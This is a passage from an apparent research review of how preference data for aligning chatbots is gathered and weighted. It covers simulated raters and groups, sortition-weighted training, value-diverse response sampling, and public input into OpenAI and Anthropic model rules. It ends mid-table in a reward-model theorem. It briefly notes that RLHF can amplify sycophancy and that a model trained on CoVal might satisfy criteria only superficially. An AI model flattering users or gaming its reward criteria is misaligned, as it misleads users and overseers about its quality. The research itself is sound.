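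One way to improve a simulator is to train it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Individuals from Macro Social Signals*, trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the price reflects their combined beliefs. To forecast the next price, the model first had to name the main groups of traders, then predict how each would react to the news and to the other groups. This training used no individual's answers.

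The researchers then tested the market-trained model on the original ratings from the PRISM project. It predicted which response a person preferred 63.3% of the time, against 62.4% for the same model without market training. Learning from aggregate signals therefore added less than a percentage point, and accuracy remained below the roughly 69% reached by reward models trained on individual people's ratings. Market training helped more in predicting how well people felt a response represented their view, raising the correlation between predicted and real ratings from 0.54 to 0.65.

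### The spread of opinion

A simulation can match the spread of opinion in a group without correctly predicting any one person's opinions, but it needs the right mix of people. Census data supplies only a few facts about each person, so developers often ask a language model to fill in the rest. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects the results.

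Researchers drew 1,000 profiles for each US state from census data on age, sex and race. Six open models then added increasing amounts of detail, starting with measurable facts such as income, then subjective ones such as political affiliation, and finally a free description. Language models used the resulting personas, about a million in total, to simulate votes in the presidential elections of 2016, 2020 and 2024 and to answer 500 questions from Pew surveys.

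In the simulated elections, profiles containing only census data came closest to the real results. The more detail the models wrote, the further left the simulated electorate moved. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the least constrained descriptions and cast the votes, the Democrats won every state in the simulated 2024 election. The leftward shift also appeared when one model wrote the personas and another voted, and asking for neutrality in the prompts made little difference. A developer could easily miss this error because a detailed persona looks more realistic than a bare one.

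Personas built from records of real behaviour might avoid the problem. In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026), Lee, Perelli and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn film reviews, shopping histories and survey answers into personas. For each demographic group in five surveys, the researchers averaged 30 personas' estimates of how likely they were to give each answer.

They measured error by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the real and simulated shares for each answer. On a yes-or-no question, this is just the gap between the two shares of "yes". If 70% of a group says yes and the simulation predicts 55%, the error is 0.15. These are some of the average errors on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans:

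| What the model knew about each simulated person | Error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.169 |
| One attribute, such as "You are male" | 0.151 |
| A persona that the model invented | 0.160 |
| A persona based on film reviews | 0.169 |
| A persona based on shopping history | 0.163 |
| A persona based on answers to a Pew survey about gender | 0.184 |
| The same source, with each persona in the correct demographic group | 0.159 |

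Personas built from outside data rarely beat a prompt with a single attribute on any of the surveys, partly because the model had to guess each person's demographics from the data, so a woman's shopping history could end up representing men. Assigning personas to the correct demographic groups reduced the error. Personas did best when they were built from the survey respondents' own answers to 80% of the questions and their true demographics. On the remaining questions, these personas beat the single-attribute prompt in all three trials, by 0.008 to 0.020.

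An error of 0.15 can change a decision, since it could put A's share at 45% when 60% of the group prefers A. Lee and colleagues tested only group averages, so their results don't show whether any persona answered as its source would have.

Simulated people also tend to disagree too little. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites earlier findings that synthetic samples can match human averages while varying less than people do. *More Is Not More* (2026) reports that more detailed personas add variety, but that the gain levels off early. It also cites research in which simulated people's opinions became more alike once they could see one another's, so having them deliberate may reduce variety further.

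### Predicting group experiments

*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu et al., 2026) simulated groups that had already taken part in three foreign-policy experiments. One tested whether people take more risks when a choice is described by lives lost instead of lives saved. Another tested whether deaths in a military incident make the incident look deliberate, and the third tested whether a proposal seems worse when it comes from an adversary.

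The human data came from 406 groups of equals and 365 groups in which a leader decided after hearing from advisers. Most groups had about four members. The researchers gave each group a simulated counterpart with the same size, roles and scenario version. GPT-4o played every member, using a profile from the original survey. For groups of equals, the researchers took the median final answer as the group's decision.

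Three experiments, each with two kinds of group, gave six comparisons between human and simulated decisions. In five of them, the change in the scenario moved both sets of decisions in the same direction. In four, the human and simulated results also matched in showing a statistically clear increase, a clear decrease or neither.

The simulation did much worse at predicting which people would react most strongly. In the individual version of the experiments, the researchers checked 108 possible links between a personal trait and the size of the effect. For 91 of them, neither the human nor the simulated results showed a clear link. The simulation reproduced none of the six links found in the human data, and it produced eleven that people did not show. In two of the three experiments, simulated group members also gave more similar final answers than people did.

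Zhu and colleagues then tested whether simulated answers could improve an estimate from a small human sample. With a quarter of the human results, the average error was 0.086 for the human data alone and 0.085 for the best combination of human and simulated data. When the human sample overrepresented some kinds of people, adding simulated answers reduced the error in 40.7% of trials but increased the average error.

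They recommend such simulations for choosing which experiments to run with people. Bias is a bigger problem when the simulations are used to train a reward model. An experiment compares two versions of a scenario, so a bias that affects both equally cancels out, but a bias in a preference label becomes part of the training data.

### Replaying 100 discussions

*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) compares simulated discussions with the real groups they were based on. The groups were solving the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle. Participants see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and choose which to turn over to test a rule such as "a card with a vowel has an even number on the back". The correct choice, which few people find alone, is every visible vowel and every visible odd number.

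People in 100 groups had answered individually, discussed the puzzle in a text chat and then answered again. Shao created a simulated member for each participant and gave it that person's first answer, but not the correct solution or the human conversation. The model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, ran in a chat mode and in a reasoning mode.

A group reached full consensus if all its members ended with the same answer, right or wrong. The human rate depended heavily on how Shao scored it:

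| Human answers counted | Number of groups | Full consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Last recorded answer of every member, including those who never posted | 100 | 24.0% |
| Answers that members actually submitted | 98 | 52.0% |
| Answers of members who posted at least one message | 100 | 57.0% |
| All answers, in groups where everyone posted | 45 | 51.1% |

About a fifth of the real participants never posted. Suppose three members of a group come to agree on an answer, but the fourth has stopped participating and the record still holds their first answer, which was different. The scoring that gives 24.0% counts this group as divided, while counting only active members makes it unanimous. Simulated members almost always posted, and each had to give a final answer. The same scoring code therefore counts many absent members as dissenters in the real groups, but almost none in the simulated groups.

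On that scoring, the consensus rate for simulated groups was 62 percentage points higher than for people in chat mode and 72 points higher in reasoning mode. In the 45 groups where every human posted, people reached consensus 51.1% of the time, compared with 85.2% for simulations in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode, gaps of 34.1 and 44.4 points. Comparing simulated answers with those people actually submitted gave almost the same gaps, 34.0 and 43.9 points. Nearly half of the original gap in chat mode therefore came from participation and scoring, but a large difference remained. Shao adopted these fairer comparisons after seeing the first results. The test planned in advance used all 100 groups and also found that simulated groups reached consensus too often.

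Simulated groups that had to keep talking agreed just as often, so the stopping rule did not explain the result. Familiarity with a famous puzzle did not explain it either. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with neutral words, groups in reasoning mode still agreed 98.7% of the time, and 74.0% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. Groups simulated with a second model, Qwen3-14B, also reached consensus too often.

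To see where the agreement came from, Shao stopped members from seeing one another's messages. Consensus in chat mode fell from 87% to 31%, so most of it depended on seeing those messages. In reasoning mode it fell only from 100% to 91%, probably because copies of the same model solve the original puzzle in the same way. Telling members to defend their assigned answers reduced consensus, but reminding them of those answers at every turn did not reduce it further.

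On the original puzzle, 84% of the simulated groups in reasoning mode agreed on the right answer, compared with 11% of the human groups. A developer who wants correct answers would prefer the simulated groups, but they predict the human groups' decisions very poorly.

Research on accuracy tests whether simulated groups reach correct answers, not whether they decide as real groups do. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas had small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google discuss how many disks were in a jar and whether to accept research papers. Discussion made groups of different models more accurate but did not help groups of copies of one model.

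The Wason task has a correct answer, unlike the question about the high street. Shao also replayed five classroom discussions, with 20 students in total, about the ethics of using AI in hiring. The error there was the opposite, with simulated members less willing to change their opinions than the students were. Five groups are too few for a firm conclusion, but they are a reason not to assume that simulated groups always agree too much.

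### Agents that speak for people

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) also studied questions without a correct answer. A pluralistic agent interviews a person and then represents them in a discussion with other agents. The researchers first had agents representing simulated people write rules for governing large teams of AI agents. The agents agreed so quickly that all 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible round. The researchers therefore had them divide a budget among four priorities, so that more money for one meant less for the others.

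In the main study, 746 people in the US each tried three ways of setting such a budget. They discussed it directly with four AI agents playing other people, had an agent represent them in that discussion, and gave their views to a single model that wrote the budget alone. They liked direct discussion best and the single model least. Having an agent represent them closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness.

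The 68% matches the questionnaire given after each process, in which agents scored 0.26 standard deviations above the single model and direct discussion scored 0.38 above it. Agents recovered less of the gap on other measures of satisfaction. They recovered 58% when people compared all three processes at the end (0.33 against 0.57) and 40% in ratings made during the process.

Even in direct discussion, each group had one person and four AI agents. Without all-human groups, the study could not test whether agents would reach the same budget as the people they represented. Participants split evenly when the researchers asked them to compare agents with a discussion among humans. Most felt that their agent had represented them accurately, but one wrote that it had been "steamrolled".

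In another 5,947 discussions, all with simulated people, Anthis and colleagues varied the instructions that people gave their agents. They measured influence by how closely the final budget matched the one a person wanted. People had more influence if their agent wrote longer messages, was less cooperative or asked for specific amounts. Influence was also greater for people whose agents spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5. Telling agents to argue more analytically had no clear effect. Two residents with the same opinions could therefore affect the outcome differently because one gave their agent more effective instructions.

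### What would a reward model learn from these errors?

Zhu, Shao, Anthis and their colleagues stopped at the simulated decisions and did not train reward models on them. Some of the consequences follow from the mathematics of the loss, and other researchers have measured a few of them, but most are inferences:

| Error in the simulated choices | Likely effect on the reward model | Basis |
|---|---|---|
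| Random mistakes about individuals | Smaller gaps between scores, in the same order | Derived from the loss; AlpacaFarm measured how noise affects training |
| Right split, wrong people | None if votes are pooled; a personalised reward model links views to the wrong people | Inferred |
| Too little disagreement | Gaps that are too large, so the chatbot drops the minority's answer sooner | Inferred |
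| A shared bias, such as a political lean | Higher scores for the favoured responses, perhaps enough to change the winner | Measured for biased labels in general; inferred for personas |
| Preference for the first response shown | Smaller gaps if the order is random, otherwise a bias | Inferred |
| Too much consensus after discussion | Contested decisions look unanimous | Inferred |
| Unequal influence among agents | Forceful instructions count as group support | Inferred |

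Training the chatbot can then magnify an error in the simulated vote. With $\beta = 0.5$, training on the residents' real votes led the chatbot to write A 84% of the time. A simulation that overstated A's support by 15 percentage points would raise this to 97%, and one that understated it by 15 points would lower it to 60%.

Position bias has a similar effect unless the developer shuffles the responses. Suppose half of the simulated raters always choose the first response and the other half vote as the residents do. With a random order, A's share falls from 70% to 60%, as it did with AlpacaFarm's random flips. A's share rises to 85% if A always comes first and falls to 35% if A always comes second, in which case the reward model scores B higher.

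Simulated users may also reward flattery. In *PRISM-X*, an automated grader gave simulated users' messages 3.4 out of 10 for sycophancy, compared with 1.2 for real users' messages. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that, under idealised conditions, a systematic preference for responses that agree with the user carries over into the reward model and pushes the policy towards such responses. The theorem concerns human raters, but the loss is the same for simulated labels. However, a simulator that flatters chatbots would not necessarily prefer flattering responses.

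Training on simulated choices may still work. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared human and machine-made preference data that cost the same. The machine-made data produced high win rates with only $200 to $400 of labels. Human data caught up on helpfulness at budgets roughly a hundred times larger, but did not catch up on summarisation at any budget tested. But those win rates measure average quality, so a chatbot can do well on them while ignoring a minority.

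A simulator's accuracy may also be a poor guide to how useful its data is for training another model. Zhao and colleagues used their market-trained model to write questions and answer them as 600 survey participants would, then trained a small model on the results. The small model's accuracy in predicting the answers of 100 other real people rose from 44.5% to 60.0%. It rose only to 46.8% with data from the simulator's untrained version, although the two simulators had differed by less than a point in predicting preferences in the PRISM data.

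Collecting more simulated labels reduces random error but leaves a shared bias in place. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, correct for this with a small set of human labels. Training adjusts a reward model in many small steps, each based on a gradient, the direction that most quickly reduces the loss. Their method combines three estimates of it:

$$\hat g = a\,g_{\text{human}} + (1-a-b)\,g_{\text{machine}} + b\,g_{\text{extra}}$$

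Here $g_{\text{human}}$ comes from $n$ comparisons with human labels, $g_{\text{machine}}$ from machine labels on the same comparisons, and $g_{\text{extra}}$ from machine labels on many others. If machine labels alone would bias the gradient by $B$, the combination has a bias of $(1-a)B$. The number of extra machine labels does not appear in that expression, so adding more cannot remove the bias. Setting $a = 1$ does remove it, but then the small number of human labels limits how far the random error can fall. With unlimited machine labels, the best compromise is

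$$a^* = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}$$

where $S$ is the part of the variation in the human gradients that the machine labels cannot predict. If $B^2$ equals $S/n$, then $a^*$ is 0.5, and four times as many human labels would raise it to 0.8. In practice the method estimates the balance during training. When Frankel and colleagues tested it with accurate machine labels, it came to rely on them almost entirely. With deliberately biased ones it settled on a mixture, which predicted preferences better than either source alone.

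For the high street, the human labels would have to come from the town's residents. Those labels could correct a simulated panel's bias towards A or B, at least on average, but they could not correct a simulated discussion in the same way, because votes on pairs of responses do not show what the residents would decide after talking to one another.

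## Whose preferences are counted, and does it change the model?

Labels from a few residents can correct a simulated panel only towards those residents' views. A preference dataset includes only the people the developer recruited and gives more weight to those who label more pairs, whereas an election gives each registered voter one vote.

Suppose the ten residents judge many questions about local policy, each time choosing between a response that makes a recommendation and one that gives both sides. The seven who prefer recommendations label 10 pairs each. The three who prefer both sides have more free time and label 40 each. If rater $i$ supplies $N_i$ labels and chooses the recommendation in a share $p_i$ of them, recommendations win this share of all labels:

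$$\frac{\sum_i N_i\,p_i}{\sum_i N_i} = \frac{7\times 10}{7\times 10 + 3\times 40} \approx 37\%$$

The reward model therefore scores balanced responses 0.54 higher, although 70% of the residents prefer recommendations. Dividing each label's contribution to the loss by $N_i$ gives every rater the same total weight, so recommendations again receive 70% of the total weight and score 0.85 higher than balanced responses.

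Giving every rater equal weight doesn't help people the developer never recruited. If 10% of the town's residents are shopkeepers but only 1% of the raters are, shopkeepers still have only a tenth of the influence their numbers would justify.

### A lottery among the raters

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) try to correct both problems with sortition, the kind of lottery used to select citizens' assemblies. They call the method Democratic Preference Optimization (DemPO).

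The developer first sets quotas so that a panel of $k$ raters roughly matches the population on characteristics such as age and education. Many panels may meet the quotas, and an algorithm called LEXIMIN assigns each of these panels a probability of being chosen. It sets the probabilities to make the lowest chance of selection for any rater as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. Raters with the same characteristics get the same chance.

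Hard Panel training uses this lottery to draw one panel and discards everyone else's comparisons. Soft Panel training keeps all the raters and weights each one by their chance of selection. Both methods divide by $N_i$, so raters don't gain influence by labeling more comparisons.

Suppose half the town is over 50, but only two of the ten raters are. Both older raters prefer B. Of the eight younger raters, seven prefer A and one prefers B. To match the town, a panel of four needs two older and two younger members, so both older raters sit on every panel, while each younger rater has a 25% chance of being selected.

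With Soft Panel weights, A's supporters have a total weight of 7 × 0.25 = 1.75, and B's have 2 + 0.25 = 2.25. A's share of the vote falls from 70% to 44%, so B gets the higher score. With a Hard Panel, the result depends on which panel is drawn. Three-quarters of the possible panels split two to two, and the rest split three to one for B. A's average share is 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 25%, which is again 44%.

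The two methods agree on average in general. Let $L_i$ be the average loss on rater $i$'s comparisons and $\pi_i$ that rater's chance of selection. The loss for a panel $S$ is the mean of its members' losses, and rater $i$ appears in a share $\pi_i$ of the draws, so

$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in S} L_i\Big] = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i \pi_i L_i$$

The right-hand side is the Soft Panel loss because the chances of selection add up to $k$. The losses are equal, but the models that minimise them need not be. In the example, a tied panel gives neither response a lead, and a three-to-one panel gives B a lead of 1.10. B's average lead across panel draws is 0.27, whereas Soft Panel training gives B a lead of 0.25. A developer who draws a single panel gets a lead of either 0 or 1.10.

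Two people now represent half the town, so if one of them is careless or untypical, the error counts four times as much as a younger rater's. The quotas also apply to one characteristic at a time, so a panel could have the right numbers of older people and women but no older women.

### DemPO on the PRISM data

DemPO requires information about who the raters are, which few public datasets record. PRISM is an exception, and earlier tests of simulated raters also used it. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and asked each about their background and values. The participants then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

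PRISM includes samples meant to match the UK and US populations, but as a whole it leans towards white, Western and educated people, and everyone in it speaks English. Participants also chose their own topics, so giving a rater more weight gives more weight to the topics that person raised. It also means the ratings seldom show how two people would judge the same pair of responses.

Sana and colleagues turned the ratings into 57,750 comparisons and set quotas for US adults on seven characteristics. The largest panel that could meet the quotas had 145 members. The team then trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters using DPO, which needs no separate reward model.

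For a test, they took a constitution of 75 principles that members of the US public had helped to write for an earlier Anthropic project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle, then ranked the models' answers to each question five times, in random order. A model earned four points for coming first out of five and none for coming last. These are the results for the largest model:

| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Average points |
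|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's own US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| All raters, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| None (the starting model) | – | – | 1.49 |

In head-to-head comparisons, the Hard Panel model beat the unweighted one 61.8% of the time, while the Soft Panel model beat it only 52.0%. The smaller models ranked in the same order. The gap between Soft Panel and unweighted training grew from 0.038 points at 1 billion parameters to 0.076 at 8 billion.

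The large difference between the two panel methods is odd, since they have the same loss on average. It may be due to chance, because the researchers trained on only one randomly drawn panel and their confidence intervals don't account for variation between draws. Dataset size may also matter, since the models trained on the two small datasets did better than those trained on the two large ones. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so the Hard Panel model saw each of its comparisons about ten times as often as the models trained on all the data.

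Sana and colleagues checked part of this by training the Hard Panel model for fewer steps, so that its parameters changed about as much as those of the full-data models, and it still came first. But it still repeated its data about six times as often as they did, and the comparison included no unrepresentative panel of 145 raters, which would have shown whether matching the population made the difference.

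The Soft Panel result of two percentage points is less vulnerable to this problem, but it combines two changes, because people with more comparisons also had more influence on the unweighted model. Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the US, and no member of the US public read any of the answers. The experiment shows that selecting raters can noticeably change a model, but it does not show that representation caused most of the change.

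### Models trained on different groups' ratings

A more direct test is to train the same model on two groups' ratings and compare the results. Ali, Zhao and colleagues did this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, a 2026 conference paper. They asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate responses to questions about gender. The responses came from a model without safety training, so that some would be offensive. Each person rated five responses for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities, on a five-point scale.

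People who rated the same response disagreed in 85% of cases. Men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher on the same measure than white participants. These percentages come from a regression for ordered categories, so they probably describe the odds of a higher rating rather than a difference in points.

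The researchers then trained seven language models with DPO, giving each group's version the same number of ratings:

| Ratings used for training | Measure | Difference in the trained model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Women instead of men | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals instead of conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White instead of Black participants | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

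All three differences were larger than chance would explain, so the choice of group changed the models, but only slightly. Training on everyone's ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with no training, about seven times the difference between training on women's ratings and training on men's. The ratings also varied widely within each group. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement about toxicity was 0.38 among women and 0.38 among men.

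GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models, and its scores agreed with expert judgments 85% of the time. But it applied one standard of toxicity and emotional awareness to every model. If conservatives and liberals have different ideas of emotional awareness, a lower score for the model trained on conservatives' ratings doesn't mean that conservatives would like it less. The researchers could have tested this by showing each group the model trained on its own ratings.

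### Does the format matter more than the group?

Ali and colleagues also kept the raters the same and changed how the training data recorded their judgments. Training on the full five-point scale lowered toxicity by 0.242. The drop was 0.225 when the ratings were merged into three categories, and 0.198 when only "agree" and "disagree" were used. The two-category version left out neutral ratings, so it also had less data.

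The way the researchers combined conflicting ratings made a bigger difference:

| Treatment of disagreement | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| Take the majority's rating | 0.158 |
| Take the first rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous cases | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating was 53% more effective than majority voting. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information, but part of the advantage may come from having more data. The 1,761 responses received 5,475 toxicity ratings, so keeping them all provides about three times as many examples as keeping one per response. Requiring unanimity would leave only about 250 responses, which could explain its poor result even if excluding minority views had no effect.

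Averaging is a fairer comparison with majority voting than keeping every rating, because it also leaves one rating per response. It was 45% more effective than majority voting and nearly as effective as keeping every rating. If two raters call a response slightly toxic and a third calls it very toxic, averaging moves the result towards the third rating, whereas majority voting discards it. For toxicity, replacing majority voting with a method that uses every rating changed the models more than replacing men's ratings with women's. A developer could recruit a representative panel and then lose much of what it contributed by reducing its ratings to a majority vote.

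### Responses have to differ before raters can

Even a representative panel can choose only among the responses it sees. Suppose the chatbot drafts one response that supports closing the high street to cars and another that presents both sides, but none that supports keeping the street open. A resident who wants it kept open must pick one of the two, and the dataset will record that choice as a preference without recording what the resident wanted.

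*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four responses to everyday requests, such as requests for travel advice. The researchers picked three of the responses to reflect contrasting values, for example a religious response to grief, a secular one and one in between. The fourth was a Llama model's usual response.

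The survey placed people on two scales from research on global values. One runs from traditional to secular, and the other from emphasizing security ("survival") to emphasizing personal autonomy ("self-expression"). People in every country varied widely on both. The researchers gave the same requests to 21 language models in English, and nearly all the responses fell towards the secular and self-expression ends. The models' range covered only 41% of people's preferences.

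Developers usually get several responses by running a model repeatedly with some randomness, which changes the wording more than the values. Only 15% of the sets of four responses produced this way contained one that expressed traditional values, and 30% contained one that expressed survival values. In the other sets, a rater who held those values could not choose a response that expressed them.

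To remedy this, Zhang and colleagues used a one-line instruction that told a model to write all four responses together and make them "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional response rose to 60%, and the share with a survival response rose to 53%. The researchers call this method negatively correlated sampling because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely.

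They also found that DPO and three other methods struggled to learn any of the four values from responses sampled in the usual way, even from PRISM, whose responses came from 21 models. All four methods improved when trained on varied responses from just one model. The DemPO experiment used PRISM's responses. Soft Panel weights may have had so little effect there partly because changing a rater's weight can't bring out a preference the rater had no chance to express.

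The researchers used the new sampling method to build a separate dataset, Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of responses, so developers can see how a group splits instead of guessing from one vote. People also explained 44% of their choices in writing.

Varied responses also give the developer a new kind of influence. Under the Borda rule, an instruction to vary the values expressed in the responses can change which response wins, as well as reveal more preferences.

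### Whose opinions existing reward models match

Most developers who download a reward model know little about the people whose preferences it was trained on. They can still give the model survey questions and compare its preferred answers with the public's. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) did this for seven openly available reward models, using conversations from PRISM and 493 questions from Pew surveys.

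Yang had each model score every possible answer to a question and converted the scores into percentages. If a model scores "yes" 1 point above "no", "yes" gets 73%. For a yes-or-no question, the model's alignment with a group is 1 minus the gap between its percentage for "yes" and the share of the group that answered "yes". In this example, alignment is 0.97 if 70% of the group answered "yes" and 0.77 if half did. Yang then averaged alignment over all questions.

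Alignment depended mostly on which reward model Yang tested, ranging from 0.73 to 0.93 for PRISM participants as a whole. But the order of the groups, from most to least aligned, tended to be similar across models. In the Pew data, the models aligned most closely with people from the American South and people with less formal education. Alignment was also relatively high for people on low incomes and supporters of neither main party, and relatively low for some religious groups and people with more extreme political views.

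These figures do not show that Southerners' preferences shaped the models. The measure depends on how far apart a model's scores are. If the model above scored "yes" 3 points higher instead of 1, it would still rank the same answer first, but its alignment with the two groups would fall to 0.75 and 0.55. If it scored "yes" only 0.1 points higher, it would seem closest to the evenly split group. A reward model that scores the answers to a question almost equally will therefore match whichever group is most divided about it. The study also tested short survey answers, which are unlike most of what a reward model scores in training.

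Yang then tried to fix the mismatch by describing a group in the prompt, for instance by telling the reward model to answer as a woman. This had little effect and often made alignment slightly worse. The models date from 2023, and prompting may work better on newer ones. To represent another group with the 2023 models, a developer would have had to change the training data or train separate rewards, which a later section covers.

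### Public input at Anthropic and OpenAI

The experiments above changed models' training data, but AI companies that have consulted the public about their models' behaviour have mostly asked for help with written rules.

The 75 principles in the DemPO test come from Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, published in 2024. Sana and colleagues report that the project recruited about 1,000 US adults, chosen to be broadly representative by age, gender, income and region. They proposed 1,127 statements about how an AI system should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. The result was a constitution, a set of written principles that guides a model's training.

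Participants voted on rules instead of comparing responses, so their preferences could affect a reward model only through someone's interpretation of the rules. An advantage of voting on rules is that one vote can apply to millions of responses, but two people who both vote for "be impartial" may disagree about which of two responses is impartial.

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries to find out whether they agreed with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Participants ranked four responses to each of up to 20 sensitive prompts and explained their choices, and OpenAI inferred rules from their answers. They did not have to read the Model Spec. OpenAI had a model write three of the four responses to reflect different opinions, which avoids some of the sameness that Zhang and colleagues found.

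A second model, GPT-5 Thinking, ranked the same responses by applying the Model Spec. It agreed with people about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the Model Spec, which OpenAI notes was probably influenced by earlier training on human preferences.

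OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a model suggested new wording and kept the versions that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the participants' explanations and drafted changes. The researcher noticed that people wanted the chatbot to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed.

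OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed some and rejected others. They weighed the participants' preferences against safety policy and against risks the survey could not show. Someone who judges a single persuasive political message, for example, does not see what would happen if a campaign generated a million. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final wording expressed what they meant.

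The survey did change a written rule. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, links the survey to new guidelines on political content. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec allows political content for a broad audience on any topic, such as a speech in favour of a candidate. It still forbids content designed to manipulate the views of a particular person or demographic group.

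### CoVal and the weight of one person's criterion

In January 2026, OpenAI researchers released another part of the survey's data, described in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). Participants had also rated criteria for a good response, from −10 (something to avoid) to +10 (something to do), and could add their own. After cleaning, the dataset had about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts.

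To score a response, the researchers add up the points for the criteria it meets and divide by the highest achievable total. Each criterion is worth its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, which is another choice of voting weights. A criterion that 16 people rate 5 on average contributes 5 × 2 = 10 points. A criterion that only its writer saw and rated 10 also contributes 10 points. A person therefore gains influence by writing criteria, much as a rater in an ordinary dataset does by labelling more pairs.

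A shorter version, CoVal-core, keeps up to four highly rated criteria for each prompt that do not conflict with each other. One prompt is about the economic advantages of polygyny, in which a man has several wives, in rural Senegal. In the full list, one criterion is that the model should avoid moral or religious commentary unless asked, and another is that it should include relevant Islamic context. The core list contains neither, so a response's score no longer depends on which of the two it follows. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

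To test whether the scores predict preferences, the researchers showed new responses to 685 of the original participants and 297 new people. The higher-scoring response won a little over 60% of individual comparisons. The scores predicted the group's preferences better, matching about three-quarters of the pairwise orderings when the researchers combined people's rankings of each set of responses into one.

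OpenAI used CoVal to evaluate five models from the GPT-5 family, not to train them. An internal version that complies more readily with harmful requests scored lowest. Hitzig and colleagues recommend the dataset mainly for diagnosis and research, and warn that a model trained to maximise the score might learn to meet the criteria only superficially.

A written rule can still affect training later. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, March 2026) explains that the company trains its models towards the Model Spec and tests them against it. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final version. Public input is one source of changes, alongside problems that staff find in testing and new products that need rules.

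The public can influence the model this way, but only indirectly. A participant's ranking affects the model only if the rule drawn from it reflects that ranking, staff approve the rule, and the company's training method gets the model to follow it. OpenAI released tests with the March post that measure how well its models follow the Model Spec. To measure the effect of public input, it would also have to compare a model trained on the revised rule with one trained on the old rule, and ask the people it surveyed which they prefer.

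## Can a reward model contradict the group that trained it?

Even if a developer recruits the right residents and trains a reward model directly on their choices, with no written rules in between, the model can contradict them. Researchers have proved that it can score a response above one that every resident prefers, and that its top-scoring response can change because the chatbot wrote one of the losing responses twice.

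### When everyone agrees

The Borda rule respects a unanimous preference. If everyone prefers S to R, then anyone who prefers R to some third response also prefers S to it, so S has the higher average win rate. But a real reward model follows the Borda rule only roughly. It computes all its scores from one set of parameters, so raising one response's score also changes others.

Ge and colleagues study the simplest model of this kind in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. A fixed list of $d$ numbers $\phi(y)$, called features, describes each response $y$, and the reward is a weighted sum of the features:

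$$r_\theta(y) = \theta_1\phi_1(y) + \theta_2\phi_2(y) + \cdots + \theta_d\phi_d(y)$$

Training adjusts only the weights $\theta$, which are the same for every response. A developer gets a model like this by freezing a language model, using its internal representation of a response as the features, and training a final layer on top. In the theorem, the raters are linear too. Each has personal weights and ranks all the responses by the scores those weights give. Training then minimises

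$$L(\theta) = \sum_{y \neq z} n_{y \succ z}\;\ell\big(r_\theta(z) - r_\theta(y)\big)$$

where $n_{y\succ z}$ is the number of raters who prefer $y$ to $z$. The Bradley–Terry loss uses $\ell(t) = \log(1+e^t)$.

The theorem covers any loss $\ell$ that falls below $\ell(0)$ somewhere and is either strictly convex, or convex and never decreasing. For each such loss, some set of responses and raters makes the trained model reverse a unanimous preference. This happens even though the model is trained on every rater's complete ranking, all pairs count equally, and some choice of weights would respect every unanimous preference, since any rater's own weights do.

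In a small example, three residents weigh two features, support for closing the high street and practical detail. Two of them give support a weight of 1 and detail a weight of 3. The third gives support a weight of −1 and ignores detail.

| Response | Support for closure | Practical detail | Value to each of the first two | Value to the third | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 1 | 5 | −2 | 0.84 |
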